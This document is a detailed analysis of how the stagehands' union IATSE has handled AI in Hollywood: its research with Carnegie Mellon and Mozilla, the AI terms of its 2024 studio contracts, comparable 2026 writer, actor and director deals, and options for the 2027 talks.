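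The center's staff first summarised the existing research, then set up three groups of faculty members, on technology, intellectual property and governance. The team met several times with the IATSE leaders most involved in technology, so they could comment on the work before it was finished. The team produced a framework on how AI and other new technologies affect the roles of IATSE members, which the union's leaders could use in contract talks.

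Neither the university nor the union appears to have published the framework. The university's description doesn't name the researchers, list the crafts they considered or give any of their recommendations.

The choice of groups at least shows which kinds of expertise the union thought it needed. For example, a costume designer's studio might want to use an image generator for early sketches. Computer scientists could judge whether the generator can keep a costume consistent across drawings. Copyright experts could say whether the studio would own a sketch made almost entirely by the generator. If ownership was in doubt, the studio would have a commercial reason to keep the designer, and the union could use that reason in its argument instead of relying on the studio's goodwill. Governance experts could then suggest a rule, such as advance notice before a production uses the generator. This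 example only illustrates how the three fields fit together, and the actual framework may have looked nothing like it.

The framework probably contained little new evidence about crews. The university describes a review of existing research and meetings with union leaders, but no survey of members, visits to productions or analysis of payroll records. Little research on below-the-line work existed at the time. The experts could still have been very useful, for instance by advising the union on which of a software company's claims to believe, but they could not have measured how many hours of work any craft had already lost to AI.

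The project's main strength was its speed. The studio contract was due to expire that summer, so the researchers had a few months at most, and peer review alone can take longer than that. Repeated meetings also let the union steer the work towards questions its negotiators would face. Arnold, who chaired the union's AI subcommittee in the talks, would have been an obvious person to use the results, though the university does not say whom it met.

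It is much less clear whether the framework made any difference. The university wrote that leaders "could use" it in negotiations, but not that they did, and its account then turns directly to the agreement that IATSE and the studios reached in 2024. That contract included terms on AI, but the union had been preparing its demands since 2023 and could also draw on the writers' and actors' new contracts. Without access to the framework, outsiders cannot trace any contract term back to it.

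### The case for and against keeping research private

IATSE had a good reason not to publish the research before the talks. An honest assessment would probably have found that AI could soon do much of the work in some crafts and very little in others. A studio that read it would have learned where the union was weakest, and perhaps which crafts to buy software for next. Union leaders may also speak more freely to researchers if employers will not read the findings.

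But outsiders can't check the Carnegie Mellon framework because they can't read it. Interested groups also commissioned the CVL Economics survey, but CVL published its figures, so anyone can see that some of the managers' answers are hard to reconcile. The framework may be more careful than the survey, or it may have worse problems. Outsiders also can't see which of its judgements about the technology have held up since 2024. Knowing that would help IATSE's members decide how far to trust the next set.

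Secrecy also limits the research's use in negotiations. The research can help a union choose its demands and prepare for the studios' arguments, but it is much less likely to persuade the studios, whose negotiators have no reason to accept a finding if they can't see the method. The university also wrote openly that the union's success in negotiations would help workers benefit from change. That view is reasonable, but it gives studios another reason to want to see the evidence.

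The case for secrecy weakens once both sides have signed a contract. IATSE and the university could have published the framework then, perhaps without the passages on bargaining strategy. They still could, although the union may hesitate because new talks are due in 2027. The parts about what AI can do are badly out of date, so publishing them would reveal little.

### What the Mozilla partnership repeats and adds

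Much of what IATSE announced with Mozilla in December 2026 repeats its work from 2023 and 2024. The union again wants to know how AI affects jobs and crafts, and plans to combine its members' experience with outside technical knowledge. The commission was also meant to include experts from the technology industry, and transparency, fairness and privacy were already among the union's bargaining aims in 2023. Repeating the research is sensible because the tools have changed greatly since early 2024, but the partners would save time by starting from whatever the commission and the university found.

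The partnership's largest addition is the promise to put "practical approaches" into effect and create technology that serves workers. Carnegie Mellon's researchers advised the union, and the commission's job was to study and recommend, so neither had to build anything. Arnold also wants to hold technology companies accountable, whereas in 2023 the union directed most of its demands at employers and lawmakers. Mozilla has more experience campaigning against such companies than a university research centre normally would.

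In their announcement, the partners did not mention contract talks or legislation, both of which the earlier commission had to consider. They also set no deadline comparable to the commission's 81 days and did not repeat the promise to identify the crafts most at risk. Arnold could still use the research in bargaining and lobbying.

Arnold said the partnership would bring workers' knowledge into "the public conversation" about AI, which would be hard to do with another private framework. The partners could publish their data on how productions use AI, with enough detail about their methods for others to check it. The union could separately work out, in confidence, what to demand from the studios. The partners would need to agree on this division before collecting any data.

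## What the 2024 studio contract says about AI

In 2024, IATSE and the AMPTP agreed two contracts, the Basic Agreement and the Area Standards Agreement, each with a new article on AI. These contracts bind the studios, unlike IATSE's principles and the Carnegie Mellon framework. According to IATSE, the Basic Agreement covers roughly 45,000 workers and the Area Standards Agreement about 25,000. Both took effect in August 2024 and expire on 31 July 2027.

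The AI article is almost identical in the *Producer–I.A.T.S.E. Basic Agreement of 2024* and the Area Standards memorandum (IATSE, 2024). The important difference between the two contracts is in their sideletters, which are letters between the two sides that set out extra terms.

### Which tools the article covers

The contracts define an AI system as any machine-based system that uses AI "as a core function". They also define machine learning, deep learning and generative AI separately, and a studio can't avoid these definitions by renaming a tool. But the rules apply to AI systems in general, so it rarely matters whether a tool is generative.

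Whether AI is a tool's "core function" matters much more. For example, an editing program might have a hundred functions, one of which generates missing frames. The contracts also let studios keep using older digital tools, including "traditional AI" for visual and sound effects, as they have in the past.

Sound editing shows how hard it could be to separate old tools from new ones. According to a 2024 New York Times article that Artdaily reprinted, editors used to remove a clink from a line of dialogue by splicing in the same word from another take. About 15 years before the article, iZotope's software let them cut out the noise directly, though this still took a trained ear. One sound editor said newer generative programs let a person with almost no training do most of the job. The older software is clearly a historical practice, and the newer programs look like AI systems. If a software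 company added the new function to an old program in a routine update, the studio and the union could each make a reasonable case, and an arbitrator might have to decide.

### The studio's right to require AI

Studios keep the right to use new technologies, including for creative elements, and may require employees to use any AI system or its output. A costume designer who objects to image generators on principle has no right under this article to refuse to use one.

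In return, employees whom a studio assigns to use an AI system stay under the union contract while doing so, and earn union rates for work such as typing prompts. Union insiders said in TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract* that this would stop studios from building a non-union workforce around the new tools, like the one that formed around computer-generated visual effects.

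The protection depends on who counts as an "employee". According to a union insider, IATSE takes the word to mean a crew worker who belongs to the local responsible for the work, so only a member of the Art Directors Guild (Local 800) could use AI for concept design. The union bases this reading on conversations with the AMPTP that both sides put on the record during the talks. Phil Saunders, a concept designer who has worked on Iron Man's suits, was not reassured, because the contract does not include that definition. He feared that a producer would design much of a film with AI before hiring an art department.

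The wording supports Saunders's concern. The clause protects employees whom the studio assigns to use AI, but it does not require the studio to assign them the work. The union could still argue that concept design belongs to Local 800 under that local's own agreement, and a record of the talks can help in arbitration when the wording is unclear. But that would be a dispute about jurisdiction, and the AI article does not change the scope of the older agreements.

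A studio could also hire an outside company to make the images. According to the summary IATSE (2024) gave voters, a new rule would at least require the studio to notify the union before subcontracting any work under the agreement.

### The rule on prompts and displacement

Under the best-known AI term, a studio may not require an employee to provide prompts, as part of union work, "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". This protects other employees, and perhaps the one writing the prompts, but only from displacement through prompts a studio requires. The contracts contain no general ban on using AI to displace people. Loeb described them more broadly after the vote, as having protections that prevent misuse of AI from displacing members.

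To win a case, the union would have to show that the studio required the prompts, that an employee wrote them in the course of union work, and that they led to someone's displacement. The first condition fails if an editor offers to use an AI tool, and the second fails if the prompts are written by an executive, who is not a covered employee. An AI system that sorts footage automatically may need no prompts, and AI agents that can carry out long tasks from one instruction will widen this gap.

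The rule is broad in one respect, because it protects "any" covered employee. It would apply if an illustrator's prompts reduced the need for a set designer, even though the two do different jobs.

Neither contract defines displacement. The word could mean dismissal, a failure to hire someone, or a cut in hours. Thomas R. Moore, a television picture editor, described a possible cut in hours to the New York Times. He usually spent about a week and a half on the first cut of an episode, then two or three weeks on revisions. He thought a credible first cut by AI could eliminate a third of editors' working days. That could reduce editors' income by a third even if they all kept their jobs.

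### Consultation, liability and scanning

When a studio requires an employee to use AI, the employee can ask for a consultation if the production schedule allows time for one. The studio has to listen but doesn't have to change its decision. Because film schedules are tight, a studio can easily use the schedule condition to refuse. The union's summary for voters mentioned the right to a consultation but not this condition.

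Employees must follow the studio's AI policies, including its rules on privacy, security and copyright. The studio can require them to get permission before using an AI tool, and it can reject the results. It must give its written policies to the union and the employees concerned. If the studio lets an employee use a personal AI system, it and the employee negotiate a reasonable payment for that use.

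The studio also takes on most of the legal risk. If an illustrator uses an image generator as instructed and another company sues them because the result closely resembles one of its characters, the studio must pay for the defence and any damages. The illustrator loses this protection if they are grossly negligent, break the studio's policies or fail to disclose the use of AI. The last condition gives editors who now hide their use of AI a strong reason to disclose it.

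The contract requires a studio to get an employee's consent before scanning their face, body or voice for use in a film or series. The studio must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, get a separate signature or initials, and show the consent form to the union before giving it to employees. It can't make consent a condition of employment. The Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* described this protection as controversially absent from the actors' contract.

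For most crew members, though, the valuable thing to copy is their work, and the AI article has no rule against training an AI system on a designer's drawings or an editor's cuts. In a memo before the vote, members of the Art Directors Guild's Set Designers Council complained that actors had kept control of their images, while designers had won no protection for the way they design, illustrate and build models. The union said the guild had not authorised the memo's official release.

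### Impact bargaining and the exception for tests

The sideletters commit studios to impact bargaining over AI. If the union asks, a studio must negotiate, "as required by law", over any effect its use of AI has on employees, but it does not have to agree to the union's proposals.

The law already required such talks, but the sideletters make it harder for a studio to argue that the union gave up its right to them when it accepted the use of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that studios would have to negotiate any time they planned to use AI behind the scenes, with very limited exceptions. In fact, they have to negotiate only if the union asks, and the union has to know about the plan to do that.

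The exception is also quite broad. It lets a studio test an AI system in real working conditions, with union crew, without bargaining over the effects. The test must be temporary, and its main purpose must be to find out whether the system works well enough. The contract sets no fixed time limit for a test and does not prohibit using the results in the finished film. The rest of the AI article, including the rule on prompts, still applies during a test.

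Many of the Hollywood locals have their own contracts with "Technological Change" clauses, written for earlier kinds of machinery and software. The Basic Agreement's sideletter confirms that these clauses can apply to AI and extends them to Hollywood locals that had none. The Area Standards Agreement's sideletter does neither. When a studio introduces AI, a worker in Los Angeles may therefore have rights that a worker in the same craft in Atlanta lacks.

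Under The Animation Guild's contract with Sony Pictures Animation, for example, the company must give the union written notice of any substantial technological change as soon as practicable (The Animation Guild, 2026). It must also deal with retraining if the change "permanently displaces" someone from a job classification. To qualify, the person needs at least one "qualified year" with that employer and must be suited to retraining for an available job. A long-serving animator could meet those conditions much more easily than a freelancer who changes companies every few months.

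### Training, meetings and arbitration

The two sides agreed that training is the preferred way to deal with the effects of new technology. A joint committee was to meet within 90 days of ratification, by mid-October 2024. It would design courses to teach workers the AI tools used in their current craft, or the skills needed to move to another craft covered by the contracts.

The union can call two kinds of meeting. At least twice a year, it can meet the studios as a group to discuss their present and planned uses of AI, but only as far as that information is already public. It can also meet each company separately every quarter, and the company must then identify any significant emerging AI technology that it uses or intends to use in production and that may affect union workers. The company meetings are potentially far more useful, because the union could learn about a tool before it reaches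 a set. However, the company initially decides which technologies are "significant".

Either kind of meeting can cover jobs affected by AI, the safety of robots and self-driving vehicles on set, bias, and retraining for experienced workers. The union can send at most eight representatives to a company meeting. They must come from crafts relevant to the agenda, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement.

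If a studio breaks the AI article, the union can take the case to arbitration. The arbitrator can award money but can't issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. The arbitrator also can't "prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System" or its output, so a studio that loses can keep using the tool that caused the harm. The union's summary left out this limit and did not state directly that studios could require AI, although it told members to read the full agreement before voting.

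### An invented example with two illustrators

Suppose two illustrators, Ana and Ben, each worked six weeks on the first season of a series made under the Basic Agreement. The second season needs the same amount of art, but the studio plans to hire only Ana, again for six weeks, and have her use an image generator.

The generator clearly counts as an AI system. The studio may require Ana to use it, and she keeps her union wages and benefits while she does. If she asks for a consultation and there is time, the studio must hold one, but it can then go ahead as planned. The studio must defend her if someone sues over an image, as long as she has followed its policies. The rule on scanning does not apply, because the studio is not copying her face or voice. The article also would not stop the studio from training the generator on drawings that she and Ben made for the first season.

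Ben's case turns on the rule about prompts, and the result changes with the meaning of displacement.

| Possible meaning of "displacement" | Has the plan displaced Ben? | What the union would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job that a person already holds | No, unless the studio had hired him for the second season and then let him go | That he had the job and lost it because of Ana's prompts |
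| Not being hired for work that people used to do | Probably | That the studio would otherwise have hired two illustrators |
| A loss of paid union work | Yes, six of the original 12 weeks | That the art was comparable and that AI caused the cut |
| Permanent loss of a job classification at a company, as in the Sony clause | Probably not, since the studio could hire him for another series | That the company would no longer need him in that role |

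Even on the broadest of these readings, the studio could argue that Ana's prompts displaced nobody, because it had decided to hire one illustrator before she typed anything. Saunders predicted this argument in 2024. He pointed out that the Art Directors Guild has no minimum staffing rule, so it can't insist on ten illustrators for a job that once took ten of them three months. Because AI's advantage to a studio is being able to hire fewer people from the start, he considered the displacement rule unenforceable.

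He may be too pessimistic. The union could reply that the budget works only because the studio requires Ana to write prompts, so the prompts are part of the cause. Two similar seasons with different crew sizes would be decent evidence. But the case would be much weaker if the production were a new film with no earlier season to compare it with, or if the studio could show that it had halved every department's budget.

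If Ben would have earned $3,500 a week, he has lost $21,000. An arbitrator who awarded him that sum would cancel the studio's saving on his wages. But if the union could win only one in three such cases, the studio would pay an average of $7,000 per case and still save $14,000, before paying for software and lawyers. It is also unclear whether an order to hire Ben would count as a forbidden injunction.

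The union could also ask for impact bargaining, perhaps seeking two weeks' pay for Ben or first refusal on the next series. The studio could refuse if the second season was really a test of the generator. The contract allows tests in working conditions, but it would be hard to argue that a whole season's art was a test. A Technological Change clause like Sony's might give the union written notice, but it probably wouldn't help Ben personally. The 2024 contract defines a qualified year for severance pay as 170 days of work. Ben worked about 30 days on the first season, so he would fall far short if a similar threshold applied to retraining.

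Most of the uncertainty would disappear if the contract defined displacement as a loss of paid hours compared with similar earlier work. Studios would strongly resist that definition because they would have to pay for nearly every hour that AI saved.

### The vote and the dispute over the terms

Members approved both contracts in July 2024, with 85.9% of votes for the Basic Agreement and 87.2% for the Area Standards Agreement. A majority in every local voted in favour. In Local 44, which represents Hollywood property workers, turnout was 71.2% and 89.2% of voters were in favour, according to IATSE Local 44's *IATSE Members Overwhelmingly Ratify Hollywood Basic and Area Standards Agreements* (2024). The previous contracts won 50.3% of the popular vote in 2021, according to TV Technology's *IATSE Members Ratify New Contracts in a Close Vote*.

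It is hard to tell from the result what members thought of the AI terms, because they had to accept or reject the whole contract. It would raise minimum wages by 7%, 4% and 3.5% in successive years, or about 15% in total, and the studios promised more than $700 million for the Hollywood workers' health and pension plans. Many crew members had had little work since the 2023 strikes and did not want another strike. Chris Brandt, a storyboard artist, told TheWrap that he expected the deal to pass by a wide margin and that he saw no future for himself in the industry if it did.

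Ivy Kagan Bierman, who chairs the entertainment labour practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gave the most favourable account of the AI terms. She told the trade publication IndieWire that the two sides had thought them through "at a deeper level", apparently compared with other Hollywood unions' terms. She liked that they would stop a studio from using one employee to displace another, as well as from displacing employees itself. She was right about the first protection, which is unusual, but the final text stops a studio from displacing employees itself only when it does so through prompts that it requires an employee to write.

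A comparison with the directors' contract gives her view some support. The directors' union listed two meetings a year with the studios about AI in its 2023 contract summary (DGA, 2023), while IATSE can also meet each company every quarter. But the studios promised the directors that they would assign directors' duties to a person, and agreed that generative AI is not a person. IATSE's AI article has no equivalent. Studios must also consult a director, or another employee under the directors' contract, before using generative AI for creative elements, whereas an IATSE member has to ask for a consultation and may be told there is no time.

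The directors' terms are also a fairly low standard. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes them as less protective than the writers' terms and attributes this to the smaller threat that AI posed to directors. Illustrators were far more exposed, and they wanted the protections the writers had. The writers' contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI programs for scripts or outlines. It also has rules on length of employment and on minimum staffing, which would have solved much of Ben's problem.

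Some of the angriest critics had helped prepare the union's position. Zach Berger, a creature designer on *Avatar: The Way of Water*, had served on the Art Directors Guild's AI task force and found none of its proposals in the agreement. Three people with knowledge of the preparations told TheWrap that the locals' task forces had proposed terms like the writers', but none of the three knew at what stage the proposals had disappeared. Christopher Glass, a production designer, asked why the contract had to state that studios could require workers to use AI. Studios might well have had that right anyway, since employers normally choose the tools, but the union gave up any chance of arguing otherwise before the contract expires by agreeing to put it in writing.

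The union's leaders replied that they could not have won a ban. Cathy Repola, who led the editors' local, told members that crews lacked the writers' leverage and that productions would leave the country if crews all refused to use AI. Much production had already moved abroad, so her concern was realistic. She and other leaders also argued that a single ban would not suit a contract covering dozens of crafts. That is a good reason to give grips and illustrators different rules, but it does not explain why illustrators couldn't have had their own, since the locals also negotiated separate terms in 2024.

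Matthew Loeb answered the critics by saying that members should do the AI work themselves. In a recording of a town hall meeting on the contract, he said they should embrace any AI job that came near their craft and "make ourselves the experts". He argued that this was how the union would keep its jurisdiction and its members would keep working.

Saunders doubted that expertise would help. He said earlier technologies had taken him a long time to learn and had added to his skills, but his 11-year-old could write a prompt as well as he could. That underrates the skill of judging and correcting an image, which the visual effects artists in the Otis College interviews still needed in early 2026. Loeb's plan does much more to protect the union's claim to the work than to preserve the number of people doing it. Local 800 would still keep the work if one illustrator with an image generator replaced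 ten, even though nine people would lose their jobs.

### What has followed since 2024

Little is publicly known about how the AI article has worked in practice. The Animation Guild, which bargains separately from the rest of IATSE, was the first to build on it. Brandon Jarratt, a guild board member, worried in 2024 that the parent union's terms would set the pattern for the animators' talks. That November the guild reached a tentative deal under which studios would notify and consult before using AI, according to Screen Daily. This improved on the AI article, under which an employee has to request a consultation, but fell well short of the ban on replacing covered work that every respondent to the guild's survey had wanted.

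Progress on training is clearer. By June 2025, workers could take a free online "AI 101" programme through the IATSE Training Trust Fund. IATSE (2025) divided the courses into understanding AI, responsible AI and using AI. The union and employers run the fund together, but the union's education department developed the programme, according to IATSE Local 478's *IATSE Training Trust Fund*. The programme is therefore not evidence that the joint committee has produced anything, and neither side appears to have published an account of its work. General courses are a sensible start, but they don't prepare an assistant editor to move to another craft, which was one of the committee's two aims.

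The committee may also lack money. Loeb signed the full text of the Basic Agreement on 3 November 2025, more than a year after it took effect. The text still has only a bracketed note about discussing a funding mechanism where the funding terms for AI training should be. The two sides may have agreed on funding elsewhere.

By December 2026, the union could have requested nine quarterly meetings with each company and four with the industry as a whole. Neither IATSE nor the AMPTP appears to have disclosed how many took place or what came of them. No grievance or arbitration ruling under the AI article seems to have become public either. The lack of public cases does not show that studios have obeyed the article, because labour arbitration is usually private, many disputes are settled quietly, and freelancers may not want to accuse a company that could hire them again. The union may also be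 reluctant to bring a weak case, since a narrow ruling on displacement could hurt it in later disputes.

IATSE promised an enforcement campaign when members approved the contracts, and it still relies heavily on members for information. In the first-quarter bulletin from IATSE (2026), Loeb asked members to tell the union whenever they saw or heard that AI would be used for work in their department. He said they should claim that work if they could do it with the technology. He added that the union had largely succeeded in securing jurisdiction over earlier technologies, partly through grievances and arbitration, but he gave no example involving AI.

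### What the union could share with Mozilla

The quarterly meetings should be one of the union's best sources on how studios plan to use AI, but confidentiality agreements may prevent it from sharing what it learns there with Mozilla. This is an inference from the contract, because the agreements are not public. Their stated purpose in the contract is to protect the companies' trade secrets, plans and other private information. A studio's lawyers would want to exclude an outside research partner that publishes its findings.

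The limits could also restrict what the union tells its own members. At most eight people can attend a meeting, fewer than the number of Hollywood locals, and they may not be free to tell an absent local's officers what they heard. If Arnold attends for the union, she could find it awkward to help Mozilla design a survey. For example, if she had learned in confidence that a studio was testing an AI dubbing tool and the survey then asked sound crews about AI dubbing, the studio might suspect a leak, even if the idea for the question came from a newspaper.

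The two sides have to agree on the wording of each confidentiality agreement, so the union could ask for an exception. A company might let researchers report how many productions use a type of tool without naming the productions or the software. Without such permission, Mozilla would do better to collect its evidence directly from crews, taking care not to breach any confidentiality agreements crew members have signed with their employers. It should keep that work separate from the union's notes of the company meetings.

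## AI terms in the 2026 contracts and the talks due in 2027

IATSE's newest studio contract, which covers visual effects workers at Apple Studios, repeats the AI terms of 2024. Lang (2026) reported the contract on 1 October in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*. Hollywood's writers and actors won new AI terms in 2026, which IATSE's negotiators can use as models in 2027.

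### Apple Studios and "Star Wars"

In June 2024, a large majority of Apple's small group of in-house effects workers signed cards asking IATSE to represent them. Apple did not recognise the union voluntarily, so the workers went through a federal election that August. All 12 who voted chose IATSE. Reaching a contract took two more years.

The group includes effects supervisors, managers, coordinators and production artists. It also includes witness camera operators, who film reference footage for the artists, and data wranglers, who keep track of technical information from the set. It does not include the outside companies from which studios buy most of their finished effects shots. Those companies handle much of the tracing and wire removal that AI now does fairly well.

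Apple has accepted the Basic Agreement's AI protections, such as the rule against requiring employees to provide prompts that displace a covered employee. These terms may help effects workers less than workers in other crafts, because the 2024 article lets studios keep using "traditional AI" for visual effects.

Apple's minimum rates will rise each year by whatever IATSE negotiates in the Basic Agreement. Lang describes this link only for pay. If the AI terms have no similar link, the union would have to bargain with Apple separately to add any AI improvements from the 2027 talks to this contract.

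On 28 July 2026, IATSE announced that on-set effects workers in the United States on "The Mandalorian and Grogu", "Ahsoka" and "Starfighter" had also joined the union (Ray, 2026, *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*). If the process takes as long as it did at Apple, they would get a contract in autumn 2028. They may well get one sooner, because Disney, which owns "Star Wars", has already signed first contracts for effects workers at Marvel Studios and Walt Disney Pictures. IATSE announced those contracts when members ratified them.

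### The writers' new rule on training

Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved a four-year contract on 24 April 2026. It keeps the AI protections from 2023 and adds one rule about training. Under the contract text (WGA, 2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a generative AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

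The rule applies only if the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the system is a commercial product open to the public. If a studio sells an AI company the right to train a public chatbot on 200 scripts, it must tell the guild and meet with it on request, but it needs no permission and owes the writers nothing. The clause sets no deadline for the notice. If the studio trained its own private model on the same scripts, it would not have to tell the guild.

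The WGA's summary for members makes the contract sound a little more generous than it is. It mentions a "commercial" system but omits the exception for affiliated companies. That exception could matter a great deal because several of the studios belong to technology companies that develop AI.

The same paragraph of the contract preserves the guild's right under labour law to request information it needs to enforce the AI terms. Other American unions, including IATSE, have a similar legal right. These requests could reveal more than the notice rule does, but a union must already know enough to ask a relevant question.

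### What the actors won

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated the most detailed AI terms of the year, which appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The terms deal mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers, and "synthetics", which are AI-generated characters that look like human actors but not like any identifiable one.

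Several of the terms close gaps in the 2023 contract. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary film footage, so the new contract gives replicas made without a scan the same protection as those made with one. Producers could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent, but they will need it for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. If an actor supplies an existing replica, the producer must pay at least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) if a live performance would have earned them.

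The rules on synthetics are less definite. Producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". The two sides did not agree on a definition of that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. An arbitrator may have to define it, as with "displacement" in IATSE's contract.

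But the actors have a better remedy. If a producer breaks these rules, their union can seek damages greater than what a human actor would have earned. A studio that risks only the wages it saved has little to lose. In the earlier invented example, an illustrator lost $21,000 of work. If a union won one such case in three, an arbitrator would have to award $63,000 in each successful case for the studio's expected penalty to equal its saving.

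The actors' terms only partly protect the crew work that a human cast creates, because a digital replica can count as a human performance under the rules on synthetics. An actor could consent to a replica and be paid for a scene that no make-up artist or camera operator worked on. The actors' union had no reason to object for those crew members, so IATSE would have to raise the issue itself.

The table compares the main AI terms with IATSE's. The entries for IATSE also describe Apple's terms.

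| Subject | Writers, 2026 | Actors, 2026 | IATSE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Studios can't require a writer to use AI for scripts | Needed for most uses of a replica, including dubbing from July 2027 | Needed for scans of a worker's face, body or voice, but not for assigning AI tools |
| Notice | Studios disclose AI material they give to a writer | Studios notify the union and bargain if they want to use a synthetic | Companies identify significant new AI tools if the union calls a quarterly meeting |
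| Pay | No set fee for training | Day rate as a minimum for an actor's existing replica, plus residuals | Union rates while using AI |
| Training data | Notice of certain paid licences, and talks on request | Same as the writers | No rule |

The directors settled last. They reached a four-year deal on 9 June after four weeks of talks, according to the Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026). Their guild withheld the terms until its board voted, so the early coverage described no AI provisions. Members ratified the contract on 25 June. *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) describes it as an attempt to protect directors' jobs.

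### Whether the unions gave in too easily

None of the three unions went on strike. In June, The Hollywood Reporter gave several reasons for this, including the shortage of work, the unions' need for health plan money and new leaders on both sides. Marc Wells rejected this account in the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), writing that the unions had "abjectly surrendered" because their leaders accept the studios' economic power and act as an arm of management. The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that wants workers to form committees independent of their unions, so it would probably have objected to almost any settlement.

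The unions' leaders described the contracts very differently. In the *Summer 2026* issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine (2026), the union's president, Sean Astin, called the actors' contract "a very strong deal" that built on the gains of 2023, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the union had achieved more than it expected. Members ratified the contract on 4 June with 91.42% in favour. However, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted, which means roughly 17% of eligible members voted for the contract. Those who didn't vote may have been content with the contract or resigned to it.

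In the actors' deal, the studios gave up their right to dub with a replica without asking, and they accepted a minimum price where there had been none, so "surrender" is too strong a word. Wells has a better case on training, where neither union won a veto or a guaranteed payment. A right to discuss money "if any" is worth little without some way to put pressure on the studio. Writers had reason to be disappointed, and The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI.

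The writers used much of their bargaining power to secure health care funding. The guild expects its health fund to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions, including $280 million in new money from the companies. According to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, its negotiators accepted a fourth contract year to get those increases. Most minimum pay rates will rise by about 11% over the four years, compared with about 15% over three years in IATSE's 2024 deal.

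IATSE could face the same trade-off, because employers pay less into the crews' health plan when crews work fewer hours. If the plan needs rescuing in 2027, the union may have to decide how much AI protection to give up in exchange for health plan funding.

### The 2027 timetable

The Basic Agreement and the Area Standards Agreement both expire on 31 July 2027, 239 days after IATSE and Mozilla announced their partnership. In 2024 the general talks opened in March, and IATSE and the studios reached a deal on the Basic Agreement nearly a month before the old contract expired, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. On a similar schedule, the union would need research to support its opening demands by about the end of February, and research that arrived after June would probably be too late.

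The writers, actors and directors will all be under contract throughout the 2027 talks. That weakens IATSE somewhat, because the studios will not face a possible strike by any of those groups at the same time. A crew strike could still stop filming, but it would also put many actors and directors out of work in an already poor market.

The length of IATSE's next contract may matter as much as its AI clauses. The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030, the actors' on 30 June, and the directors' four-year contract that summer. An IATSE contract of the usual three years would expire on 31 July 2030, within three months of the others, and the studios would have to settle with all four groups at about the same time. A four-year contract would expire in 2031, after the others had probably settled.

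The studios proposed the fourth year in the actors' talks for stability, and they are likely to ask IATSE for the same. The union would have good reason to refuse or to demand major concessions in return. A four-year deal would also fix its AI terms until 2031. The 2024 article is less than three years old and already fits poorly with AI agents that need very few prompts.

### Demands IATSE could make

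IATSE has not announced any AI demands for 2027, though when it appointed Arnold, its director of Canadian affairs said she would help protect members' interests "at the bargaining table". Publishing its demands now would give the studios months to prepare their answers.

The easiest demand to win should be notice of training licences, because the studios have now granted it to two other unions and would find it hard to explain why only crews should be left out. If a studio licensed 100 finished films to the maker of a public video generator, it would have to notify the writers and the actors. The 2024 article would not require it to notify IATSE, although the films also contain the work of set designers, costume designers, camera crews and editors.

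Payment would be harder, partly because hundreds of crew members may have worked on each film. One solution would be to pay a share of the licence fee into the crews' health and pension plans, which already receive IATSE's share of residuals. That would avoid calculating what each gaffer or set decorator contributed, and it would combine two demands that might otherwise compete.

IATSE could also copy the actors' rule on damages. This would make it much more expensive for studios to break the existing rules, and the union would not have to reopen the argument it lost in 2024 over whether studios may use AI. A minimum staffing rule would protect jobs more directly. The writers extended theirs this year to more streaming and pay television series, so the studios do not oppose such rules in every case. But they would fight much harder against one for illustrators or editors, whose numbers they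 may hope to reduce with AI.

### Research that could be ready in time

A survey of crews is the most obvious project the partners could finish before the talks. If they drafted it in December and sent it out in January, they could have basic results by the end of February. With replies from a random sample of 400 members, they could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share whose employer had required them to use AI. The same precision for each of five crafts would take about 2,000 replies. Negotiators could learn from the survey which problems are common, but not how many jobs AI has eliminated.

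Mozilla could also test public image and video generators, which would not require any studio's permission. Its researchers could choose 50 films released before a generator's training ended and 50 released afterwards, describe a scene from each without naming the film, and generate images from the descriptions. They could then ask each film's designers whether they recognised specific elements of their work. If, for example, designers recognised such elements for 30 of the older films and 5 of the newer ones, the result for the newer films would be an estimate of how often people see a resemblance by chance. The most likely explanation for most of the difference would be that the generator was trained on the films or on pictures of them.

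Such a test would support a demand for payment by showing that crews' work has value to AI companies. It could not show that a studio had sold the films, because a developer might have copied stills or trailers from the internet. The partners would also have to choose scenes without famous costumes or buildings, which a generator could have learned from many other sources.

Controlled comparisons of work done with and without AI are unlikely to be ready for these talks, because a company would first have to agree to take part. To use such evidence later, IATSE could seek a reopener, a clause that lets the two sides renegotiate one subject before the contract ends. A reopener on AI in early 2029 would give researchers about two years to collect data. But the studios could still refuse to change anything unless the clause also let the union strike over AI at that point.

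## Earlier partnerships between unions and technology companies

Other American unions partnered with technology companies before IATSE, and their agreements are old enough to have produced some results. In December 2023, the AFL-CIO, the federation to which IATSE belongs, signed an agreement with Microsoft. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.8 million members, announced a training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

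### The AFL-CIO's agreement with Microsoft

The agreement had three aims, according to the joint announcement from Microsoft (2023). The company would inform union leaders and workers about trends in AI, workers would give their views to the people developing it, and the two sides would work together on public policy and skills.

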